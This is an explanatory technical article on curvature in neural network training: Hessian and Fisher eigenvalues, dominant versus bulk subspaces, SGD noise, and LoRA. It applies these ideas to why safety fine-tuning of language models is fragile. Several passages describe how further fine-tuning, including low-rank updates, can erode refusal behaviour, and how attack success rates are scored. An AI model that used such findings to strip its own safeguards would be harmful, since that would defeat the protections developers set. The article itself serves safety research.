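# High-curvature directions in neural network training and the fragility of safety fine-tuning

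## The basics of curvature, fine-tuning and safety training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make it do some job well. Each setting of the weights has a loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The loss changes quickly when the weights move in some directions and hardly at all when they move in others, and curvature measures this difference. Researchers first studied curvature to understand why training works. Developers now train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training, sometimes on harmless data, can undo that, and researchers have applied the same mathematics to this problem.

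### Slopes, steps and the stability threshold

For a language model the usual loss is cross-entropy. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the training text. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight goes up. Together the slopes point in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent goes the other way:

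new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient over a whole training set takes a lot of computation, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a noisy estimate of the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

The Hessian describes how the slopes of the loss change as the weights move, which the gradient does not. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights it has 10^18 entries, so software computes only the few largest eigenvalues instead of the full matrix. Moving the weights along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes the slope in that direction but not in any perpendicular direction. The eigenvalue is the rate of that change, which is the curvature in that direction, and the largest eigenvalue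 is called the sharpness. If the loss is pictured as a valley, a large positive eigenvalue corresponds to steep walls and an eigenvalue near zero to a nearly flat floor.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate the consequences with a loss that has just two weights and eigenvalues of 20 and 1. With the axes lined up conveniently, it is

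L(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²)

The loss 10x² + 0.5y² has its minimum at (0, 0) and is steep along the x axis and flat along the y axis. At the starting point (1, 1), the loss is 10.5, of which x contributes 10, and the gradient is (20, 1). Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 20η and y by 1 − η. With a learning rate of 0.09, those factors are −0.8 and 0.91, so x changes sign at every step but gets closer to 0, as does y. After ten steps the loss is down to 0.19. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. Now x gets farther from 0 at every step, and after ten steps the loss is about 383, even though y is closer to 0 than it was at the lower rate.

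In general, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which for positive a means η < 2/a. The steepest direction sets the tightest limit, so a step is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. In the example, the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. This limit also slows progress in the flat direction, where y cannot shrink by more than a tenth per step.

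For plain gradient descent on the full training set, the threshold is a surprisingly accurate guide, even though real losses are only roughly quadratic, and only near a given point. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness tends to climb during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss fluctuates from step to step but still falls in the long run. When they trained an image classifier with steps so small that the threshold never came into play, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

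Other training methods shift the threshold. Polyak momentum, in which each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, raises it from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran ten optimisers of this general family over a wide range of learning rates. Once they corrected each learning rate for the optimiser's built-in amplification, the sharpness curves nearly coincided at low rates. Each optimiser's own threshold took effect only at high rates. They used small networks and large batches, and did not test optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, the usual choice for language models. Cohen and colleagues note that with small batches the sharpness does not settle at any fixed value.

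### Dominant and bulk subspaces

In networks that sort images into k classes, the Hessian typically has about k large eigenvalues and many small ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) based their analysis in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* on this split. The dominant subspace (their "top subspace") consists of all linear combinations of the k leading eigenvectors, and the bulk subspace consists of every direction orthogonal to it. Any vector in weight space, including the gradient, is the sum of a part in each subspace. The part in the dominant subspace is called the vector's projection onto that subspace.

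A vector's overlap with the dominant subspace is the squared length of its projection onto that subspace divided by the squared length of the whole vector. In the two-weight example, the dominant subspace is the x axis, which is the steep direction. The gradient (20, 1) projects to (20, 0), so its overlap is 400/401, or 99.8%. The move that would reach the minimum is (−1, −1), which goes equally far along the steep and flat directions, so its overlap is only 50%.

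A random vector in a space of N dimensions has an expected squared overlap of k/N with a subspace of k dimensions. For ten directions among a billion weights, that is one part in a hundred million, so even a small overlap can be far above chance. Some papers report the overlap without squaring it, which makes the same gradient look more concentrated. For example, a squared overlap of 0.90 becomes 0.95.

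### The cost of a small change in behaviour

The Hessian is defined for a particular loss. To study behaviour, it is often more useful to measure how far the model's output probabilities move. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the old model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

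Let p be the probability the model gives to a response, and let d be a small change to the weights. Expand log p at the new weights to second order in d, and subtract it from log p at the old weights. The constant terms cancel. The term proportional to d contains the average gradient of log p under the model's own distribution, which is zero, because probabilities sum to one before and after the change. Only the second-order term survives:

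KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

F is the Fisher information matrix, equal to minus the average Hessian of log p. For a parameter change d, dᵀFd is the sum over F's eigenvectors of each eigenvalue times the squared distance moved along that eigenvector. Doubling d quadruples this sum, and moving along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero adds nothing at this order of approximation.

Suppose a toy model with two weights, a and b, refuses a certain request with probability 0.9, and its log-odds of refusal are 10a + b. If a falls by 0.1, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.045 (the exact value is 0.059), and the refusal probability drops to 0.77. If b falls by the same amount, the formula gives a hundredth of that divergence, and the probability drops only to 0.89. If b rises by ten units for each unit a falls, the refusal probability does not change at all, so the Fisher matrix has one steep direction and one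 exactly flat one.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply the formula to safety. They compute F on prompts that call for safe behaviour and define a subspace, called the safety-sensitive subspace here, as the span of F's leading eigenvectors. They measure lost safety as the drop in the average log-probability of the desired responses. This equals the KL divergence if the model matches the desired behaviour exactly before fine-tuning, which no real model does. They show that their main theorems hold under a weaker condition, that the loss of safety is at least ½ dᵀFd up to an error that shrinks with the cube of the change.

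Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, for a cross-entropy loss, F is one of two parts of the Hessian on the same inputs, and the other part vanishes as the model comes to fit its data perfectly. The true Fisher matrix averages over responses that the model itself would produce. They warn that a common shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", uses the responses in a dataset instead and in general need not capture curvature. This warning applies to the measurements of Springer and colleagues, who took their gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, rather than on the model's own samples.

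### Rank and LoRA

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into a sum of pieces, and the number of pieces equals the rank. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a positive number called the singular value. A full-rank matrix can still have nearly all its size in a few pieces, so researchers also use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest.

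Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W and trains only an addition to it:

W + BA

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, with r much smaller than m or n. The product BA has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r, and it is scaled by a constant factor α/r before being added to W. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can permanently add the scaled product to W, so the model runs no slower than the original.

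GPT-3, the biggest model Hu and colleagues adapted, has attention matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, or 150,994,944 weights each. A rank-1 update to one of them has 24,576 trainable numbers, and a rank-8 update has 196,608, or 0.13% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried.

A low-rank update can still be large, since even a rank-1 update can change all 151 million entries by any amount. The rank limit also doesn't confine training to a fixed subspace, because the sum of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2. LoRA restricts the rank of the change, while the training data determines its direction. It can therefore allow, at least in principle, large changes in behaviour, including the loss of safeguards.

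### How developers train and test refusal

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text. Safety training comes later and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers minimise cross-entropy on a mix of ordinary prompts with good answers and harmful prompts with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples but were often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

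Reinforcement learning often follows. The model generates responses, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and training raises the average reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on human comparisons of responses. The objective in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model, which discourages the trained model from drifting too far from it. *RISA* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains on human comparisons of responses without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Older training rewarded the model for refusing correctly. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a scheme that penalises unsafe content according to its severity, so refusal counts only partly measure the safety of a model trained this way.

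Most experiments still report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model complies with. The crudest way to compute it is to search each response for stock phrases and count any match as a refusal. The list in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which follows a widely used earlier one, contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A compliant answer could easily contain one of those last three, and this method would then count a successful attack as a refusal.

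The alternative to a phrase list is to have a second language model judge the responses. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama-Guard-3-8B agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were safe responses it marked as compliant. Phrase lists and judges can therefore err in opposite directions. Some groups use a graded scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Springer and colleagues, for example, had a judge score harmfulness from 1 to 5 on 520 requests. Because scoring methods differ in these ways, comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

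### Four small subspaces

Papers in this field have found at least four different kinds of important low-dimensional structure, which are easy to mistake for one another.

| Object | Where it comes from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant subspace of the training loss | Leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, on training data | Weight directions in which the training loss curves most |
| Safety-sensitive subspace | Leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix, on safety data | Weight directions in which safety behaviour changes fastest |
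| Low-rank weight change | Weights after training minus weights before, or LoRA's BA | Where the weights moved, and in what form |
| Activation direction | The vectors inside a network as it processes text | A pattern that differs between inputs, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers |

The training loss and safety behaviour can have quite different steep directions because they involve different data. For example, if the earlier two-weight loss is paired with a "safety loss" of ½(x² + 20y²), moving 0.5 from the minimum along y, the original loss's flat direction, raises the original loss by 0.125 and the safety loss by 2.5. Real models may or may not have this mismatch, and a Hessian computed on mathematics problems is not enough to determine which directions are steep for refusals.

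The direction in which weights move during training need not match the directions of high curvature, as the earlier move from (1, 1) to (0, 0) showed. This matters for a popular way of identifying a candidate safety subspace. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) computes the safety weight difference (the weights after safety training minus the weights before) and uses its leading singular directions as the subspace. This calculation uses no second derivatives, so a result about that subspace is not by itself a result about the Fisher matrix.

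The rank of a change also depends on the training method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests by full fine-tuning and found that the change had a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. Rank-1 LoRA made the model about as safe, so refusal evidently did not require such a high rank.

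Activation space is different from weight space. A layer of GPT-3 produces a vector of 12,288 numbers for each token, and that vector changes with the input. The matrix that produces it has 151 million weights, which are the same for every input. Springer and colleagues prove that if the training signals reaching a square matrix on safety data all lie in the span of r directions in activation space, then the (empirical) Fisher matrix for those weights has rank at most r times the matrix's width. At a width of 12,288, even one activation direction allows up to 12,288 separate weight directions. So even if a single direction controls refusal in the activations, many directions may control it in the weights.

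### Three claims

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient and reported that, soon after training begins, it lies almost entirely in the dominant subspace of the training loss.

They also suggested that learning may happen there. If g is the gradient, a step of −ηg lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of g, so discarding the small part of g in the bulk subspace should make little difference. They note that this argument holds only if the linear approximation does, and that approximation fails soonest in steep directions. In the two-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.09, the linear formula predicts that the first step will lower the loss by 36, but the loss starts at 10.5 and falls by only 3.7.

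The remaining claim is that safety depends on a small number of weight directions so sensitive that a slight move along them breaks it. Springer and colleagues state this in terms of the Fisher matrix on safety data. But Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety-specific subspace in both the weight changes and the activations, and report finding none.

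## Why gradients point along a few high-curvature directions

Computing every eigenvalue of a Hessian is practical only for very small networks. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) computed them all for networks with as few as 18 weights. The simplest data were two clouds of points in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the network had to tell which cloud a point came from. After training, two eigenvalues were outliers, much larger than the rest, which were close to zero. Enlarging the network to 434 weights added many more eigenvalues near zero but no new outliers. Widening the clouds until they overlapped made the outliers larger.

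In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) then varied the number of clouds from 2 to 50, with one class per cloud. In their main plots, the number of outliers equals the number of classes. In their appendix, the count depends on how the cutoff is chosen. For one network with 20 classes, cutting at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gives 4 outliers, while cutting at the largest ratio gives 21. Networks that used tanh, an older nonlinearity, showed no clear cutoff. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, found the same pattern at larger scale, with roughly ten outliers in an image classifier that had 28 million weights and ten classes.

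### Measuring the gradient

The loss can have a few high-curvature directions without the gradient pointing along them, so Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient's alignment separately. Their measure, f_top, is the squared overlap of the gradient g with the dominant subspace. They trained with SGD but calculated both the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set, so the measurement did not include minibatch noise.

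They tracked f_top in three networks: a small fully connected one on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), a small convolutional one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, also on CIFAR-10. In all three, f_top started low and soon rose close to 1. For the digit network, the 20 leading eigenvectors held 20% of the squared gradient before training. After 50 steps, the first ten held 93% and the next ten held 1%. That network has about 90,000 weights, so a random vector would have about 0.01% of its squared length in a ten-dimensional subspace. The gradient was spread over several of the ten eigenvectors, and the leading eigenvector had sizeable entries in every layer, not just the last.

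Finding eigenvectors is slow, so for a wider range of cases they used a cheaper measure:

overlap(g, Hg) = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

Software can compute Hg, the product of the Hessian H and the gradient g, without storing H. It takes the dot product of the gradient with a fixed copy of g, then differentiates the result with respect to the weights. The cosine of the angle between g and Hg is near 1 if H stretches g without turning it much. With a random vector in place of g, the estimated cosine is about 0.87 if the vector lies inside the dominant subspace and close to zero if it is drawn from the whole weight space.

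The averages late in training ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Digit classifiers averaged 0.96 or 0.97 whether the researchers removed the hidden layers, lowered the learning rate, enlarged the batch or changed the nonlinearity. A convolutional network trained with Adam averaged 0.89, and a network fitting a noisy sine curve, a task with no classes, averaged 0.99. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, had the lowest average, but it was still 0.86, so a gradient concentrated in steep directions does not show that a network is learning anything general.

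If the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, f_top would be at least the square of this overlap, so an overlap of 0.86 would guarantee only that f_top is at least 0.74. The overlap can also be high when f_top is low, since a gradient lying exactly along a flat eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue would score 1 too. However, Gur-Ari and colleagues also plotted f_top directly for several of these cases, including Adam and shuffled labels, and it rose there as well.

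Adam rescales the gradient before stepping, so even when the gradient lies in the dominant subspace, the weights may move mostly in other directions. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) measures the steps themselves and finds that SGD's steps overlap most with the leading eigenvectors, while the overlap for Adam's steps is only around 0.05.

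Gur-Ari and colleagues then tested whether the dominant subspace stays the same during training. They took the leading eigenvectors at a later step and averaged the fraction of each that lay in the earlier subspace. From about step 100, this average stayed substantial over long stretches of training, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the subspace. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors soon drifted away. The average began to drop once the dominant subspace was taken to have more than nine dimensions, which is one fewer than the number of classes.

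The number of outliers depends on the number of classes in the labels. When the ten digits were relabelled as odd or even, only two outliers remained, though the images still fell into ten natural groups.

### A model with two steep directions

To see how this could come about, Gur-Ari and colleagues solved a very simple classifier by hand. Every example of class 1 is the same vector μ₁, and every example of class 2 is the same vector μ₂. Both vectors have d entries and length 1, and they are perpendicular. The model has one weight vector per class, θ₁ and θ₂, so it has 2d weights. It gives an input x the scores θ₁·x and θ₂·x, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Write m₁ = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ for the margin by which the correct score wins on class 1, and m₂ = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂ for the margin on class 2. The cross-entropy loss is then

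L = ½ log(1 + e^(−m₁)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−m₂))

The weights affect the loss only through these two margins, so changing the weights without changing either margin does not change the loss. The loss is therefore exactly flat along 2d − 2 independent directions, or 1,998 out of 2,000 when d = 1,000. It has no slope or curvature along them, so the Hessian has rank two and the gradient stays in the remaining plane throughout training.

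One Hessian eigenvector raises θ₁ along μ₁ and lowers θ₂ along μ₁ by the same amount. The other does the same along μ₂. If the model gives the right answer on class 1 with probability q, the curvature along the first eigenvector is q(1 − q), which is ¼ when the model is guessing and shrinks as it becomes confident. With a small learning rate η, both eigenvalues are about 1/(ηt) after many steps t. In real networks, the sharpness usually rises before it falls, as Gur-Ari and colleagues saw in theirs. A model that starts out guessing does not reproduce that rise.

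The researchers also simulated versions with 2, 5 and 10 classes and a little random spread around each class's vector. The bulk was no longer exactly flat in these simulations, but the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace.

In the hand-solved version, however, the gradient lies in the steep plane only because the loss has no slope in any other direction. If the bulk had even a slight slope and curvature, the gradient might be expected to leave the steep plane, because small steps on a quadratic loss shrink the steep parts of the gradient fastest. In the earlier two-weight example, with eigenvalues of 20 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.09, the gradient's overlap with the steep direction falls from 99.8% to 0.1% in 50 steps. Gur-Ari and colleagues answer this objection by noting that the bulk of their model is exactly flat and that the linear approximation may fail late in training,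 but this leaves open what happens in a real network.

One plausible explanation is noise in the gradient estimates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a quadratic loss on which every gradient estimate contains random error. The error keeps pushing the weights off the valley floor, and a displacement in a steep direction produces a much larger gradient than an equal displacement in a flat one. If noise leaves the weights of the two-weight example 0.01 from the minimum in both directions, the gradient is (0.2, 0.01), and its overlap with the steep direction is back to 99.8%.

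Deng and colleagues derive a critical step size, which depends on the current weights. Steps smaller than this tend to lower the overlap between the gradient and the dominant subspace, and larger steps tend to raise it. Once the overlap is high enough, though, it falls at any step size. With a constant step size and a distant starting point, the overlap first falls and then settles at a high value. On this account, the overlap is high mostly because the weights bounce between the steep walls of a valley. The proof assumes that the dominant subspace takes up a fixed share of all dimensions as the model grows, which is very unlike ten directions out of 90,000. I therefore think this mechanism could operate in real networks, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

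### What they inferred

From the concentrated gradient and the persistent subspace, Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that gradient descent may happen mostly inside the dominant subspace. To second order, one step changes the loss by

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

Their argument keeps only the first term, but the second is largest for this kind of gradient. For a gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a, the two terms add up to −η‖g‖²(1 − ηa/2). This sum is zero when a = 2/η, and Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness hovers around this value.

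Gur-Ari and colleagues also warned that discarding the bulk part of the gradient might change the spectrum or make the subspace move, and they left that experiment to others. Later projection experiments contradict the inference, because steps confined to the dominant subspace often fail to lower the loss. Deng and colleagues set out to explain these results.

### Where the steep directions come from

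The measurements of the gradient itself remain valid, but we still need to explain why the Hessian has about as many high-curvature directions as there are classes. Sagun and colleagues started by splitting the Hessian into the Fisher information matrix and a part that shrinks as the model fits its data. The Fisher matrix combines the gradients of the network's outputs, and each example contributes a few directions to it. If all examples of a class have similar output gradients, the matrix has only about as many high-curvature directions as there are classes.

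Papyan (2019) worked out in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* how this similarity produces outliers. The Fisher matrix is an average of vvᵀ over many vectors v, without first subtracting their mean, so a large mean produces a large eigenvalue. For example, with the two vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), the average of vvᵀ has eigenvalues of 100 and 1. The large one comes entirely from the shared mean, (10, 0), and subtracting that mean first would give eigenvalues of 0 and 1.

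In a classifier, there is one v for each pair of example and possible label. It is the gradient the example would have if it carried that label, weighted by the probability the model gives that label. Papyan found that in trained networks these vectors gather into one tight cluster per true class, with the clusters far apart. With C classes, the C cluster centres produce C large outliers. He predicted the sizes of the outliers from a C × C matrix of averages, without analysing the full Hessian, and the predictions were close for three architectures on three image datasets, over a wide range of training-set sizes. In a ResNet-50 trained on part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the vectors first grouped by hypothetical label and regrouped by true class only around the 18th pass through the data.

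Papyan later checked the attribution by removing pieces of the matrix. The C outliers disappeared when he removed the piece built from the class averages, and the main bulk disappeared when he removed the variation within classes. This is strong evidence that the class-average piece contains the outliers, but it describes the matrix at given weights and doesn't explain why training produces such well-separated clusters.

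Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, found a simpler way to approximate the high-curvature directions. For each of the C classes, they average the ordinary gradient over the examples of that class to get g_c, then subtract the overall gradient g. The C vectors g_c − g, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. For ten classes, the limit is nine dimensions, which matches the point at which persistence began to drop in the 2018 measurements. In two small image classifiers, this span nearly coincided with the span of the nine leading Hessian eigenvectors once training was under way.

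Liao and Kyrillidis start their derivation from Papyan's vectors. For any one example, the gradients for all possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, sum to zero, so the terms for the wrong labels sum to minus the term for the right label. Substituting this removes the hypothetical labels and leaves an average of ordinary gradients within each class, weighted by the probability of the right label. They prove that dropping those weights hardly changes the span of these averages if gradients vary little within a class. They do not fully prove that the span must match the Hessian's leading subspace.

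Class structure explains the steep directions better than it explains why the gradient lies along them. The overall gradient is a weighted average of the class gradients, so it always lies in their span, and it would lie in the dominant subspace if the two were identical. But Liao and Kyrillidis found that the overall gradient is usually much shorter than the class gradients, which means that the class gradients largely cancel. Even if their span differs only slightly from the dominant subspace, much of what remains after this cancellation could lie outside that subspace.

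In *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) study a one-layer classifier trained on k clouds of points, much like the toy model with spread added. They prove that, soon after training begins, both the weights and the outlier eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the span of the cloud centres, with an error that shrinks as the clouds get tighter. Learning in this setting therefore takes place in a small subspace. They also study a two-layer network on a harder problem, in which no straight boundary separates the classes. There, SGD sometimes gets stuck at a poor classifier. When it does, there are fewer outlier eigenvectors, but the weights still line up with them.

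None of this determines how many steep directions there are in a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, so the number has to be measured.

### Whether the subspace really stays still

Liao and Kyrillidis also question the evidence that the dominant subspace persists. If the weights barely move between two measurements, the Hessian barely changes, so its leading eigenvectors will look stable in any network. Under mild smoothness conditions, the overlap falls short of 1 by at most a constant times the squared distance the weights moved. A small enough learning rate can therefore bring the overlap arbitrarily close to 1.

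Their remedy is to divide by the distance:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / distance moved

Suppose one network's subspaces have an overlap of 0.99 after the weights move 0.1, and another's have an overlap of 0.9999 after the weights move 0.01. Both have an instability of 1, although the second looks far more stable when judged by overlap. Instability has the opposite weakness, since a very long move automatically makes it small. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore require both a high overlap and a low instability. Their objection applies most directly to comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints. Gur-Ari and colleagues compared subspaces across hundreds of steps or more, giving the weights more time to move, but they did not correct for distance either.

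Liao and Kyrillidis trained three networks with plain SGD, four times each. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the overlap was close to 1 for almost every subspace size they tried, from 5 to 20, but only the nine-dimensional subspace also had consistently low instability. They explain its slow movement with a bound for training in very small steps. Under this bound, the span of the centred class gradients can turn quickly only if the Hessian maps a substantial part of the gradient outside that span, which it cannot do when bulk curvature is low. The bound assumes a gap between outliers and bulk, and they list the origin of that gap as an open problem.

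The third network was a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using each batch's statistics. The overlap between successive checkpoints was again close to 1, but the instability measure showed that the subspace was not settling. There was no longer a clear gap between outliers and bulk, and the centred class gradients had an overlap of only about 0.6 with the nine leading Hessian eigenvectors. This network differed from the two-layer one in both depth and batch normalisation, so it is unclear from this experiment which was responsible.

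## Why the loss falls along the flat directions instead

Gur-Ari and colleagues did not test whether the loss still falls when one part of each training step is removed. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) did, in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*. They split every SGD step into its projections onto the dominant and bulk subspaces of the training loss, then trained with only one of the two. The bulk part alone did nearly as well as the whole step, while the dominant part alone achieved very little. This is the opposite of what we would expect if networks learned in the dominant subspace.

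### Training with one part of each step

Song and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits and a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They also trained a two-layer Transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For all three networks, they minimised the mean squared error, using batches of 50 examples and a constant learning rate (0.01 for the digits, 0.001 for the others). The dominant subspace had one dimension per class, so ten for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and two for SST2.

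Each run began as ordinary SGD. The researchers tracked the unsquared overlap between the full training-set gradient and the dominant subspace, smoothed over recent steps, and intervened once it passed 0.95 (about 0.90 when squared). From then on they recomputed the leading eigenvectors at every step and followed one of two rules:

dominant-only: new weights = old weights − η Pg

bulk-only: new weights = old weights − η (g − Pg)

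Here g is the gradient on the current batch, and P projects it onto the dominant subspace.

With dominant-only updates, the loss stopped falling in all three networks, and over a long run it slowly rose. Bulk-only updates lowered the loss as well as SGD did, although they discard most of each step. The weights moved away from the switching point at similar rates under SGD and bulk-only updates, but stayed close to it under dominant-only updates.

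The networks had not finished learning at the switch. The convolutional network classified only about 53% of its training images correctly, and the Transformer classified about 69% of its sentences correctly, on a task where guessing would get about half right. Dominant-only training also stalled with cross-entropy loss, and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8. In a preliminary test on the whole MNIST dataset, bulk-only training matched SGD in test accuracy too.

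Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, repeated the experiment in a distributed setting. They trained four copies of a network for five SGD steps, each on its own data, and then averaged the weights. Training stalled when they kept only the dominant part of the averaged update, but the loss stayed close to that of normal training when they kept only the bulk part.

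### Noise and the overlap

To find out why the gradient points in such an unhelpful direction, Song and colleagues switched the digit network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, keeping the learning rate at 0.01. The overlap fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 almost at once. When they switched from full-batch descent to SGD instead, it jumped from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The loss and the leading eigenvalues changed smoothly in both cases, so the landscape around the weights had not changed abruptly.

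With full-batch descent from the start, the overlap stayed near 0. Yet SGD and full-batch descent followed similar paths, and at a given step their weights were much closer to each other than to their starting point. Smaller batches, which give noisier gradients, raised the overlap and left the loss curves much the same. Adding random noise to full-batch descent also raised the overlap.

The measured gradient was again computed on the full batch, so the noise must have acted by shifting the weights slightly. This is direct evidence from real networks for the noise mechanism that Deng and colleagues analysed on a quadratic loss.

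### A valley with two weights

Song and colleagues reproduce the effect with a loss that has one steep and one flat direction:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

To imitate batches, they use two versions of this loss, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, which average to L. SGD picks one of the two at random for each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step changes the weights as follows, with the same random sign in both lines:

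x becomes 0.9x ∓ 0.01y

y becomes 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

Full-batch descent leaves out the random terms. Starting from (1, 1), it reduces x to about 0.00003 in 100 steps, while y only falls to 0.99. The gradient of L is (1000x, y), which is now about (0.03, 0.99), so it points almost entirely along y, the flat direction.

Under SGD, x never settles. On average, each step multiplies x² by 0.81, and the noise adds 0.0001y². These effects balance when 0.19x² = 0.0001y², so x is typically about 0.023y from zero. The gradient there is about (23y, y), and its projection onto the x axis is 99.9% as long as the full gradient. This fraction drops whenever x passes close to zero, but it is very high most of the time.

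All the lasting progress is along y, which shrinks by 0.01% per step and is down to about 14% of its starting value after 20,000 steps. The random changes to y largely cancel. The typical size of x also falls, but only because the noise in x is proportional to y. If updates are restricted to the dominant direction, y stays fixed, x keeps fluctuating with a typical size of around 0.023y, and the loss stays near 0.76y².

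The gradient is misleading because noise cancels most of the loss reduction it predicts. At a typical x, the pull towards x = 0 removes about 0.05y² of loss per step, and the noise adds the same amount back. Movement along y removes only 0.0001y², 500 times less, but nothing undoes it. The linear argument for learning in the dominant subspace omits the loss added by the noise, so the 0.05y² looks like progress.

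The example matches the bulk-only result less closely. Bulk-only updates would freeze x at its value when the switch was made, and at a typical x, the x term accounts for a third of the loss. Weaker noise removes the discrepancy. With noise terms of plus and minus 10xy, x typically accounts for only 0.5% of the loss but still 92% of the gradient's length. This is possible because the loss multiplies x² by 1,000 relative to y², whereas the squared gradient multiplies it by 1,000,000. A network can therefore be so near the minimum along the steep directions that freezing them barely affects the loss, while its gradient still points mostly along them. The similar loss curves of SGD and full-batch descent suggest that the real networks were in this state.

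From this, Song and colleagues propose that the training loss is shaped like a narrow valley. Its walls rise steeply along the dominant subspace, and its floor slopes gently downhill through the bulk subspace. Noise keeps pushing the weights a little way up the walls, where the downhill direction is mostly back towards the floor. The model learns as the weights drift slowly along the floor. They offer this as a plausible explanation, and their only theory for it is the two-weight model.

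*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes a similar picture, which it calls a river valley. In its account, a high learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream but also keeps them bouncing between the hillsides, which hides the progress. Lowering the rate at the end lets the weights settle, and the loss drops. In the two-weight model, too, cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the loss from about 0.76y² to 0.53y² within a few hundred steps, while y hardly changes.

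Most directions in the bulk subspace do not lower the loss, though. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) moved a classifier's weights by 0.1 twenty times, each time in a new bulk direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. The loss went from 0.5295 to 0.5293. A bulk direction chosen without using the gradient is therefore likely to leave the loss almost unchanged, and a bulk-only update lowers the loss because it keeps the part of the gradient that lies in the bulk.

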